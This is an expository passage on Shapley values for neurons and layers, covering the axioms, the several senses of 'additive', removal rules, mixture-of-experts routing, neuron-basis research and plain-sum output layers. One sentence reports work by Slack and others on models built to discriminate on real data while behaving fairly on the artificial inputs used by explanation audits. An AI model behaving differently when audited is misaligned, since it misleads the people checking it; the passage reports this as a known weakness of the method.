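# Shapley values for the neurons of a layer: what they assume about additivity

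## Cooperative games, the Shapley value and the several meanings of "additive"

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group produces among its members. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together but not the moves by which they achieve it. Economists and political scientists have since applied it widely (Serrano, *Cooperative Games*, 2007). Machine-learning researchers later used it to measure how much each part of a model contributes to the model's performance. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys uses in which the parts are input features, training examples or whole models in an ensemble. The same calculation works for one layer of a neural network, with the layer as the group and each neuron as a player.

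Computing Shapley values for neurons involves several different kinds of addition. A neuron adds up its inputs, the scores add up to a total, and one of the axioms behind the scores concerns adding two games together. None of these facts implies that the network's output is simply the sum of its neurons' contributions, though some papers treat one of them as if it implied another.

### A layer as a team

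A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Take a layer with n units (a unit is whatever receives a score, in the simplest case a single neuron) whose outputs are h₁ to hₙ. Each unit j in the next layer multiplies those outputs by its own weights, adds the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

$$z_j = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ji}\,h_i$$

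The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to $z_j$ and passes the result on. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v that assigns a number to every subset of them. In a layer game, the players are the units of one layer, and the rest of the network stays fixed. A coalition S is the subset of units left running while the others are off. The value v(S) is a number measured on the network in that state, such as its accuracy on a test set. The choices of what "off" means and what to measure both strongly affect the scores. For the arithmetic below, it is enough to treat a unit that is off as having an output of zero.

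Serrano describes the Shapley value as a good normative answer to the question of who should get what in a cooperative game: those who contribute more to their groups should be paid more. This justification does not carry over to neurons, which have no claim to payment, but the formula and its provable properties do.

Rozemberczki and colleagues follow the usual convention that the empty coalition has value zero, v(∅) = 0. But a network with an empty layer still produces an output, because the biases and the later layers still run, and some of its answers will be right by chance. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (Stier, Gianini and colleagues, 2018) therefore subtracts the empty layer's accuracy from every value. Leaving v as it is and keeping track of the constant gives the same scores, because the formula uses only differences between values.

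### The formula, worked once by hand

The marginal contribution of unit i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which generally depends on S. A unit may add a lot to an empty layer and nothing to a nearly full one whose other units already perform the same function, or the reverse.

The Shapley value deals with this dependence by averaging. Switch the whole layer off, then switch the units on one at a time in some order, and write down how much v changes as each one joins. Do this for every possible order and average each unit's entries. In symbols, write $\Delta_i(S)$ for the marginal contribution of i to S, and $B(i,\pi)$ for the set of units that come before i in order π. Then, summing over all n! orders:

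$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Delta_i\big(B(i,\pi)\big)$$

Stier and colleagues give a three-player example small enough to do on paper. Alone, A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 2. The pairs are worth v(AB) = 4, v(AC) = 3 and v(BC) = 3, and all three together are worth 5. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
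| B, A, C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Many orders put the same set of units ahead of i, so one can group them. Exactly |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! orders have the set S, and nothing else, in front of i, which gives the other common form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_i(S)$$

For A in the example the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 each for joining B or C alone, and 1/3 for joining both. That makes 1/3 + 2/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 1.5 again. (Anyone coding from Stier and colleagues should use their permutation form. Their subset form, as printed, subtracts v(S − i) from v(S) for sets S that never contain i, so every term is zero.)

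### The axioms, and what they have to do with teamwork

Why average over orders, and why give every order the same weight? The standard justification is a short list of requirements:

- Efficiency: the scores of all units add up to v(all units) − v(no units).
- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a unit that never changes v, whichever coalition it joins, scores zero.
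- Additivity: if v and w are two games on the same units, a unit's score in the game v + w is its score in v plus its score in w.

Rozemberczki and colleagues call the last requirement linearity, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020) call it "additivity in performance metric" in *Neuron Shapley*. Shapley proved that the average above is the only rule that meets all four requirements.

The formula satisfies these axioms, as a short check shows. In any one order, each unit starts from the value the previous one reached, so the marginal contributions telescope to v(all) − v(none), and their averages over all orders have the same sum. A null player's marginal contribution is zero in every order, so its average is zero. If i and j are symmetric, swapping their places in an order gives j the marginal contribution that i had, and since the swap pairs up all the orders, their averages are equal. The marginal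 contribution of i in v + w is the sum of its marginal contributions in v and in w, so the averages add too. The check assumes only that v assigns a number to each subset.

The converse, that no other rule will do, needs a second way of writing a game. Define the dividend d(T) of a set of units T as the part of the value that appears only when every member of T is present. (The name in full is Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi.) For a single unit it is v({i}) − v(∅). For a larger set it is whatever remains of v(T) after subtracting v(∅) and the dividends of all the smaller non-empty sets inside T. Every game is then a sum of its dividends:

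$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S} d(T)$$

In the worked example, the dividends of A, B and C alone are 1, 2 and 2. The pair AB is worth 4, while A and B separately are worth 3 in total, so d(AB) = 1. The dividend of AC is 0. The dividend of BC is 3 − 4 = −1, because B and C partly duplicate each other. These six dividends sum to 5, the worth of ABC, so the dividend of ABC is 0.

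Now take the simple game that is worth d(T) when all of T is present and nothing otherwise. Units outside T are null players and get zero. Units inside T are symmetric, and efficiency makes them share d(T), so each gets d(T)/|T|. Additivity then puts the pieces back together, and there is no freedom left:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

This version of the formula is the most useful one for interpreting a unit's score. A gets its own 1 plus half of the joint 1 with B, and C gets its own 2 minus half of its overlap with B. Both score 1.5, even though A is weak alone but useful with B, and C is strong alone but partly redundant with B. B scores 2, the same as if it did not interact with either unit, because its bonus from A and its penalty from C cancel.

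Ghorbani and Zou mention a more extreme case as evidence that the Shapley value takes interactions into account, in which two neurons help when both are present or both absent and do harm when only one is present. If the value is 0 with both or neither and −1 with just one, each neuron has a solo dividend of −1 and half of a joint dividend of 2, so each scores exactly 0. The calculation includes the interaction, but the scores don't show it, since two neurons connected to nothing would score the same. A score of zero therefore does not show that a unit is useless, although the null player axiom guarantees that every useless unit scores zero.

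### Five things called additive

| What people call additive | In one line | A tiny example |
|---|---|---|
| The sum in a pre-activation | A unit adds its weighted inputs before its nonlinear function | Inputs 3 and 2, both weights 1, bias −4: z = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 |
| An additive game | v(S) is a constant plus one fixed number for each member of S | A is worth 1, B is worth 2, and together they are worth 3 |
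| The additivity axiom | A unit's score in v + w is its score in v plus its score in w | A score of 0.3 on one test image and 0.1 on another makes 0.4 on the two together |
| Efficiency | All the scores add up to v(all units) − v(no units) | 1.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 5 − 0 |
| Superadditivity | Two coalitions with no member in common are worth at least as much merged as apart | v(AB) = 4, which is at least 1 + 2 |

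The pre-activation example shows how much these meanings of "additive" can differ. Suppose that the inputs 3 and 2 come from the two units of a small layer, that the unit receiving them applies a ReLU, and that its output is v. The pre-activation is 1 with both units running, −1 with only the first, −2 with only the second, and −4 with neither. After the ReLU, v is 1 for the pair and 0 in the other three cases. The inputs add exactly in the pre-activation, but the game is as far from additive as a two-unit game can be, since neither unit is worth anything alone and the whole value is a joint dividend. The Shapley values are 1/2 each and sum to 1, as efficiency guarantees.

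Efficiency is the item in the table most likely to mislead someone reading a chart of neuron scores. It holds for every game and constrains only the total for the full layer, so bars that sum exactly to the network's accuracy need not be independent contributions, even though they look like it. In an additive game, the scores of any subset would also sum to what that subset would achieve. That works only when the dividend of every coalition of two or more units is zero, which the axioms don't guarantee.

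The additivity axiom is about adding games that have the same units. It does not assume that any of these games is additive, so the units within each game can interact in any way. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a medical model used at several hospitals that may not share their test data. Each hospital computes the neurons' scores on its own cases, and the scores are then added together. Similarly, a researcher can score a layer one test image at a time and average the scores at the end, as long as v is itself an average over images.

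Every additive game in which the empty coalition is worth nothing is superadditive, with equality for every pair of disjoint coalitions. The ReLU example is also superadditive, though it is not additive. The A, B, C game is not superadditive, because B and C are worth 2 each alone but only 3 together.

### Does the value function have to be superadditive?

Superadditivity has caused some trouble in the literature on networks. Stier and colleagues correctly observe that accuracy is not superadditive. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of cases right with the layer empty and 70% with either half of the layer alone. Each half is worth 60 points, so superadditivity would require the two together to be worth at least 120, which would mean an accuracy of at least 130%. Stier and colleagues conclude that one cannot derive symmetry, efficiency and additivity for such games, and that one cannot combine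 several games on a neural network without first finding a superadditive payoff.

The conclusion does not follow, because the check of the axioms above works for any v. Their own worked example is a counterexample, since it is not superadditive and its scores still add up to 5. The survey by Rozemberczki and colleagues also uses a non-superadditive game as its worked example (two players worth 11 and 14 alone are worth 23 together), and the scores there sum to the total of 25. Combining games does not require superadditivity either. For example, accuracy on two pooled test sets of equal size is the average of the two accuracies, so every unit's score on the pooled set is the average of its two scores.

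Shapley proved his 1953 theorem for superadditive games, so a careful reader could mistake superadditivity for a requirement. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) removed the assumption with a new and simpler proof that covers all games, "not necessarily superadditive". The larger class is, if anything, more convenient for the dividend argument. A piece with a negative dividend, such as the −1 shared by B and C, is not itself a superadditive game. In the class of all games, the axioms can be applied to such a piece directly, whereas in Shapley's class it must first be moved to the other side of the equation.

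Whether the same axioms determine a unique value can depend on which games one admits. Dubey also looked at simple games, in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1. For example, a coalition S of neurons could be worth 1 if the network still classifies a particular image correctly when only S is running in the layer, and 0 otherwise, provided the network gets the image wrong with the layer empty. Over all simple games, the axioms still single out the Shapley value. They do not over monotonic simple games, in which adding a player never turns a 1 into a 0. The sum of two such games is not simple, because the full team is worth 2, so the additivity axiom never applies. Dubey restored uniqueness there by changing one axiom.

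*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms don't have to be applied to every conceivable game to determine the scores in a given game v. It is enough to apply them to the subgames of v, meaning v restricted to some of its players, and to the games built from those by adding and subtracting. For a layer, each of these games is about that layer, so a practitioner studying a single network doesn't need axioms about unrelated games.

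The axioms still hold without superadditivity, but a lower bound on each unit's score is lost. In a superadditive game (with the empty coalition at zero), a unit's marginal contribution to any coalition is at least what the unit is worth alone, so its score is too. C is worth 2 alone but scores 1.5, which is below this bound. Accuracy is not monotonic either, as Stier and colleagues note, because a network with fewer parts sometimes does better. A score can therefore be negative, which is a legitimate result and means that the unit lowers accuracy on average over the orders.

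Stier (2024), in *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, shows that with n units, values between 0 and 1 and an empty layer at 0, no unit's score can fall below −(n − 1)/n, because adding the unit to the empty layer cannot lower the value. A unit would reach that bound only if adding it to any non-empty coalition took the value from 1 to 0. In practice, Stier found most scores close to zero or positive. The dissertation still describes monotonic payoffs as "required for nice properties of the Shapley Value", and calls payoffs that fail superadditivity "non-additive". That label is unfortunate because a payoff can be both non-additive and superadditive, as when two units are worth 1 together and nothing apart. This kind of non-additivity, where units are worth more together than apart, is what makes a single unit's score hard to interpret.

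### How the idea reached neural networks

Around 2004, Keinan and colleagues became the first to divide credit among neurons this way, with damaged brains in mind. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, computes a score for each component from measurements made under many different combinations of lesions. Such a lesion study closely resembles a layer game, because the experimenter knocks out a set of parts and measures what the system can still do. Knocking out several at a time can reveal that two regions back each other up. Stier and colleagues, who recount this early work, also mention two related lines of research. One is a feature-selection algorithm by Cohen and colleagues. The other is a study of individual brain structures by Kötter and colleagues, who found that the structures' Shapley values correlated strongly with measures of how central each structure is in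 the brain's wiring.

Keinan and colleagues' 2004 paper already has "artificial and biological networks" in its title, so Stier is a little generous in crediting Florin Leon with bringing the Shapley value to artificial networks in 2014. Leon does seem to have been early in using the scores for pruning, or deciding which neurons to delete. On XOR, the Iris flowers and three other small problems, Leon ended up with at most four hidden neurons. The value function combined a correlation coefficient with an error measure, and Stier and colleagues complain that Leon does not explain this choice in any depth.

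Stier and colleagues applied the pruning idea to image and text classification in 2018, with accuracy as the value function and the neurons of one layer as the players. They say they were also the first to discuss how to turn a network into a game as a question separate from pruning. Two years later, Ghorbani and Zou scaled the method up to full-sized image classifiers, scoring thousands of convolutional filters across all layers at once. They rightly treat the value function as a black box that takes in a network and returns a number, and don't require it to be superadditive.

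*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ShapKAN. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network puts a learnable curve on each connection, and each node adds up its inputs. Fan and colleagues call this the network's "additive property" and say that it "naturally corresponds to a cooperative game". Their list of fairness axioms includes the null player, efficiency and symmetry, but omits additivity. Those three axioms do not single out the Shapley value, because a rule that split the total equally among all neurons except the null players would also satisfy them. In the game of A, B and C, that rule would give each player 5/3.

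## Choosing the players and deciding what removing a unit means

A node that adds up its inputs doesn't make a game additive, but Fan and colleagues have a point in connecting the two, because the sum makes it easy to define what a coalition is. Each unit of a layer supplies one term, $w_{ji}h_i$, to each pre-activation in the next layer. To run coalition S, one keeps the terms of the units in S, puts something else in place of the others, and recomputes everything downstream:

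$$z_j(S) = b_j + \sum_{i\in S} w_{ji}\,h_i + \sum_{i\notin S} w_{ji}\,r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the number that replaces a removed unit's output, and the removal rule is the procedure that sets this number. When $r_i = 0$, the term disappears.

The units of an ordinary layer don't feed one another, so removing one leaves the outputs of the rest unchanged. The layer's outputs need computing only once per input, and only the later layers have to run again for each coalition. The same holds for the neurons inside a language model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes such a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that the model's layers read from and add to. Removing the neuron removes one term from that total.

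### Input features have no off switch

Most Shapley values in machine learning are scores for input features, whose absence is much harder to define than a neuron's. A model that expects a patient's age cannot run without one. Setting the age to zero describes a newborn, and setting a pixel to zero usually makes it black. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares three substitutes for absence: a fixed baseline value, a value drawn at random from the data, and a conditional expectation, which averages the model's output over data points that match the input on the features that are present. These substitutes give very different scores for the same model. All of the scores are Shapley values, so the theorem that the Shapley value is unique doesn't help in choosing a substitute.

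Removing a unit by setting its output to zero is easier to justify for some types of unit than for others. A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero on every input that fails to activate it, so the later layers have often received that value. A sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1 but never quite reaches zero, and zero has no special meaning for it. A unit's zero point can also be moved without changing the function the network computes. If we add 10 to a unit's output, we can compensate by subtracting 10 times its weight to each unit in the next layer from that unit's bias. But if the original output was 3 and the weight is 1, dropping the unit's term now takes away 13 instead of 3.

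Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom of affine scale invariance requires a variable's score to stay the same when the variable is rescaled or shifted, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Removing a unit by setting its output to zero violates this axiom. Replacing the output with its average, or with its value on another input, satisfies the axiom because those values shift along with the output.

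### Zero, the average, or a value from another input

Ghorbani and Zou fix a removed filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. They still call this "zeroing out", which someone reimplementing the method could easily take literally. They use the mean rather than zero because it stops information from flowing through the filter while preserving the average level of the signal that the layer passes on.

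Replacing a unit's output with its average can introduce a value the unit never produces. For example, a unit whose output h is 0 on half the images and 2 on the other half has an average of 1. Suppose the next unit computes ReLU(h − 1), which is 1 on an image with h = 2. Replacing h with its average lowers the result to 0, so the unit scores 1. If h is instead replaced with values from other images, the result is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the unit scores 0.5.

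Resampling, as this last rule is known, uses only values that the unit really produces, at the cost of many runs per coalition. It also raises a further choice when several units are off. Their replacements can all come from the same other input, which preserves the relations among them, or each from a different one. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this matters with two variables that are both 0 on half the inputs and both 1 on the other half, and a model that multiplies them. Treat the variables as units and take an input on which both are 1:

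| Removal rule | v(no units) | v(either unit alone) | v(both) | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Resampling, separate inputs | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Resampling, one shared input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Efficiency holds in every row, but v(no units) changes with the removal rule, and so does the total that the scores add up to. Two papers that use different removal rules therefore divide different quantities among the units, even if both report the accuracy of the same network.

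The choice of rule depends on the question. Replacing a unit's output with zero suits pruning, because a pruned network lacks that unit's term. Replacing it with its average suits questions about information. Under this rule, a unit that outputs 5 on every input scores zero, even if later layers rely heavily on that 5, because a constant carries no information about the input. (If the output is a sum over units, using the average also makes every score in the prediction game zero over the whole data set, as the next section explains.) Resampling suits comparisons between this input and others like it.

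The conditional expectation is a poor choice for layers. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each feature value occurs in only one data point, the first feature to join identifies the input and receives the whole difference, so all the features end up with equal scores regardless of the model. The same would happen to active units, because their outputs are continuous numbers that hardly ever repeat exactly. Averaging over near matches reduces the problem, but it is unclear how close a match should be. The method can also give credit to features the model ignores. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi found that the other seven still received non-zero scores because they correlated with those three.

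### States the network never met in training

In a random order, a unit is equally likely to join at any position. In a layer of 1,000 units, half of the marginal contributions are therefore measured with fewer than 500 other units running, although the network was normally trained with all 1,000. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, prepares a network for some of these states, but rarely for those with very few units running. Ghorbani and Zou found that an image classifier's performance falls to zero or close to it when few enough filters are running.

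*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises the corresponding objection about input features. Its example is a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third produces an input that cannot occur. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, but its arbitrary behaviour on them still affects the scores. The paper cites Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so that the explanations looked fair.

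The units of a layer are at least as interdependent as those three features, since they are all computed from the same previous layer. Resampling gives each removed unit a value it takes on some other input, but there may still be no input that produces the resulting combination of values.

How much these unfamiliar internal states matter depends on the purpose. Pruning produces networks with missing units, so their behaviour is relevant however strange their internal states are. When the aim is to explain ordinary predictions, the states are a serious problem, because a score can mostly reflect how the later layers react to damage. Retraining the network for each coalition would remove the unfamiliar states, but it would measure what the remaining units could learn to do, not what they do now. Ghorbani and Zou keep all the weights fixed because even fine-tuning the network for every coalition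 would take far too much computation.

### When dropping one term changes the others

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the definition of a coalition. The units of such a layer are experts, which are small networks. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router picks a fixed number k of experts and assigns them weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their outputs.

Suppose the router selects k = 2 experts, A and B, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and outputs 10 and 5. The layer outputs 6 + 2 = 8, and dropping B's term leaves 6. But many routers rescale the weights of the selected experts to sum to 1. If B is removed before this rescaling and only A remains, A's weight rises to 1 and the layer outputs 10, so removing B raises the output by 2 even though B's term was +2. A router that must select two experts will instead replace B with a third, C, which contributed nothing to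 the original output. An expert's Shapley score is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether removal happens before or after routing.

In *SHAPE*, a method for pruning experts, Zhang (2026) recognises that removing one expert may alter how the others behave. Also, the router always selects exactly k experts, so normal operation never shows how k − 1 of them would perform. Zhang calculates values from the router's selections, without running the model on the smaller sets. The value of a set of k experts is the number of tokens for which the router chose exactly that set. For the set with one expert missing, Zhang counts the distinct selections that contain the remaining experts and multiplies that count by a factor small enough that no marginal contribution is negative.

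Zhang justifies the factor by a "monotonicity requirement of cooperative games", but the Shapley value has no such requirement. Zhang does state that the result is not the exact Shapley value of a full game. The larger difference is that this v does not depend on the model's output. It measures routing patterns, which may be a good guide to pruning but do not measure what an expert contributes to an answer.

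### One layer or the whole network

The games so far have kept the other layers intact. In a network where unit u feeds unit w, the output might be 1 if both are running and 0 otherwise. In the game on u's layer, w is always on, so adding u raises the value from 0 to 1 and u scores 1. Likewise, w scores 1 in the game on its own layer, where u is always on. If both are players in the same game, the whole value is a joint dividend that they split equally, so each scores 0.5.

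The two layer scores add up to 2, although the network's output is 1. This happens because, by the efficiency property, each layer's scores sum to the full difference between the network's output when intact and its output with that layer off. Adding scores across ten layers can therefore count the same output ten times.

Layer games can also miss a contribution. Suppose u and w are in different layers of a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, and each can produce the output of 1 without the other. With u's layer off, w still produces the 1, so u scores 0, and w scores 0 for the same reason. The joint game again gives them 0.5 each.

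Ghorbani and Zou reject layer-only scoring on these grounds. They call treating a layer's neurons as input features a "trivial approach" and write that the resulting score is undesirable because it leaves out interactions between neurons in different layers. The backup example supports their objection, but the objection is slightly too broad. A layer game still runs the other layers, so a unit's score reflects whether those layers can use its output. The game only leaves out cases where units in the other layers are removed.

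The joint game has drawbacks too. For Inception-v3, an image classifier, Ghorbani and Zou had to score 17,216 filters together. Coalitions are also harder to describe, because removing units from an earlier layer changes the outputs of the remaining units in later layers, so the $h_i$ in the formula above are no longer fixed numbers. The layer game suits someone who plans to prune one layer and leave the rest alone, because it matches that intervention. Claims about which units matter most in the entire network require the joint game.

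### Passing scores back layer by layer

One way to score early layers with less computation is to score the last layer first, divide each unit's score among the units that feed it, and continue backwards. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, works this way. Each step is a Shapley calculation, but the final scores generally aren't the Shapley values of any game the user had in mind.

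Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate this with the function x₁·x₂·x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The product is 1 only when all three are present, so the three-player game has a single dividend, and each player gets 1/3. Now suppose the network first computes x₁·x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. The last step has two players, which get 1/2 each. Passing the first half back gives x₁ and x₂ 1/4 each. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the split changes:

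| How the scores are computed | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Layer by layer, x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| End to end | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The three inputs play identical roles in the function, so both layer-by-layer results violate symmetry. Efficiency survives, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

The network's wiring determines which units are grouped together when credit is divided, and a unit loses credit merely because it is combined with another one early. This is a peculiar way for wiring to matter, even if a study of a network's insides ought to be sensitive to it. If every step were a plain sum, the grouping would make no difference, since each term would keep its own amount all the way back, so the discrepancy comes entirely from the non-additive steps.

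### Splitting one unit into two

End-to-end scoring removes the dependence on bracketing, but the scores still depend on how the layer is divided into units. Suppose two units have outputs a = b = 1 and v = ReLU(a + b − 1.5). Together they give 0.5, and either alone gives 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

If we replace b with two neurons that each have the same incoming weights as b and half its outgoing weight, each supplies 0.5 to the sum, and the network computes the same function on every input. Any two of the three units now supply at most 1.5, which is not enough to make the ReLU's output positive, so all three are necessary and each scores 1/6. The share of a drops from 1/4 to 1/6, although a itself has not changed, and the two halves of b together get 1/3.

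Splitting a unit can also lower its total score. If the output were 1 whenever the sum reached 1, and 0 otherwise, a and b would each suffice alone and score 1/2. With b split into halves, a still suffices alone but neither half does. The score of a rises to 2/3, and the halves get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. Splitting is sure to be harmless only in an additive game, where each half gets exactly half the original unit's score.

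Kumar and colleagues describe a similar problem for input features, using the conditional expectation. They start with two features, A and B, and add a third, C, that is an exact copy of B. In the two-feature game, A's score gives equal weight to its marginal contribution alone and with B known. With C as a third player, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3, because A now more often joins after B or its copy. If B were a sensitive attribute and C an innocuous one that matched it perfectly, two fairness audits of effectively the same model would disagree because only one counted C as a player.

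Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature is cut into m equal pieces, the Shapley scores for smooth functions converge, as m grows, to those of integrated gradients, a different method that moves all the features together from the baseline to their actual values and accumulates each one's share of the change. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley value gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, exactly the 5 to 1 ratio of the inputs. A pre-activation is also a sum, so if v depends smoothly on a single pre-activation and removing a neuron means setting it to zero, ever finer splitting leads to scores proportional to the terms $w_{ji}h_i$. The departures from proportionality in the original scores therefore come from the particular way training divided the sum among neurons.

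### Are single neurons sensible players?

Treating each neuron as a player is worth defending only if neurons are meaningful pieces of the network, and for some years many researchers thought they weren't. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding" because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

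A pre-activation is a sum over neurons, but it is equally a sum over the layer's principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. This additive structure therefore cannot determine whether the players should be neurons or principal components. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components are the better basis for explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

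Another option is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder as players. This second model represents a layer's activity with a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Unlike the neurons, these features reproduce the layer only approximately, so v(all players) is the value for a worse network than the original. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically degraded a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

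Opinion moved back towards neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. In Inception v1, architectural problems and weak tools had made the late layers look incoherent. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. The audits behind this estimate are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

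In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. The second is closer to what a Shapley score measures. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the inputs that activate it might look incoherent, but it makes the same contribution each time.

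Some neurons have several functions, and a score computed over a whole test set blends them. One way to avoid this is to score each input separately and average only within groups of similar inputs. This also separates the effects of positive and negative activations, since a neuron's activation has only one sign at a time.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. In game terms, the experiment tested one well-chosen coalition for each forward pass and found that its value was close to that of the full team. The Shapley value averages over coalitions of every kind, most of which lack many of the strong neurons, so the result doesn't imply that other coalitions would also come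 close to the full team's value.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same 2.9% allowance. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the necessary share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Larger models therefore have more players that matter on any one token, and the credit for a prediction gets spread more thinly. The same post adds a caution about experts: in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of the neurons came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens.

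On balance, the 2026 work makes neurons a reasonable choice of players in language models, if only because we can now often say what a scored neuron does. But it does not make their contributions independent. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model answer a factual question wrongly usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If 100 such neurons support an answer worth 1, symmetry and efficiency give each a score of 0.01, whether any one of them is enough to produce the answer or all 100 are needed. This holds however clear each neuron's meaning is.

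## When the output is a plain sum: scores without coalitions

The ambiguity between units that are each enough on their own and units that are all needed disappears when a layer's outputs reach the network's output through a weighted sum and nothing else, because no unit's contribution then depends on which others are running. The last hidden layer of a network that predicts a number, such as a house price, usually has this wiring. So does the last hidden layer of a typical classifier, as long as one measures the logits, the raw class scores that the network later converts into probabilities. For an input x, the output is

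$$y(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,h_i(x)$$

Take the prediction game, in which v(S) is the network's average output over a data set with only coalition S running, and let a removed unit output zero. Write E for the average over the data set. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,E[h_i]$$

When unit i joins S, the constant and the terms of the units already in S stay as they were. The difference is the new term alone:

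$$\Delta_i(S) = w_i\,E[h_i]$$

The coalition S does not appear on the right-hand side, so this quantity is the same in all n! orders. The Shapley value is its average over those orders, which gives $\phi_i = w_i E[h_i]$. Every dividend of two or more units is zero, and the additive prediction is exact for every coalition.

Computing the scores takes one pass through the data to find each unit's average output, and then one multiplication per unit. A program that samples random orders would get the exact answer from a single order. This makes a plain sum a good test for scoring code. If the scores differ between orders by more than rounding error, the code has a bug.

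Here is a small case with three units, four inputs and b = 1. The entries are the terms $w_i h_i(x)$.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output | 13 | 9 | 3 | −1 | 6 |

The Shapley scores, in the last column, are 2, 0 and 3. They add up to 5, which is the average output (6) minus the output that remains when the layer is empty (1).

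*Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley Value* (Besner, 2021) calls two players disjointly productive if there is no gain from cooperation when one joins a coalition that contains the other. If one of them leaves the game, the other's Shapley score does not change. In a plain sum, every pair of units is disjointly productive, so someone who prunes one unit doesn't need to score the others again.

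### What the sum contributes to the game

Some papers on neuron scoring, including Fan and colleagues' work on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, treat a node's summation as the reason a cooperative game is appropriate. The sum does give removal a clear meaning.

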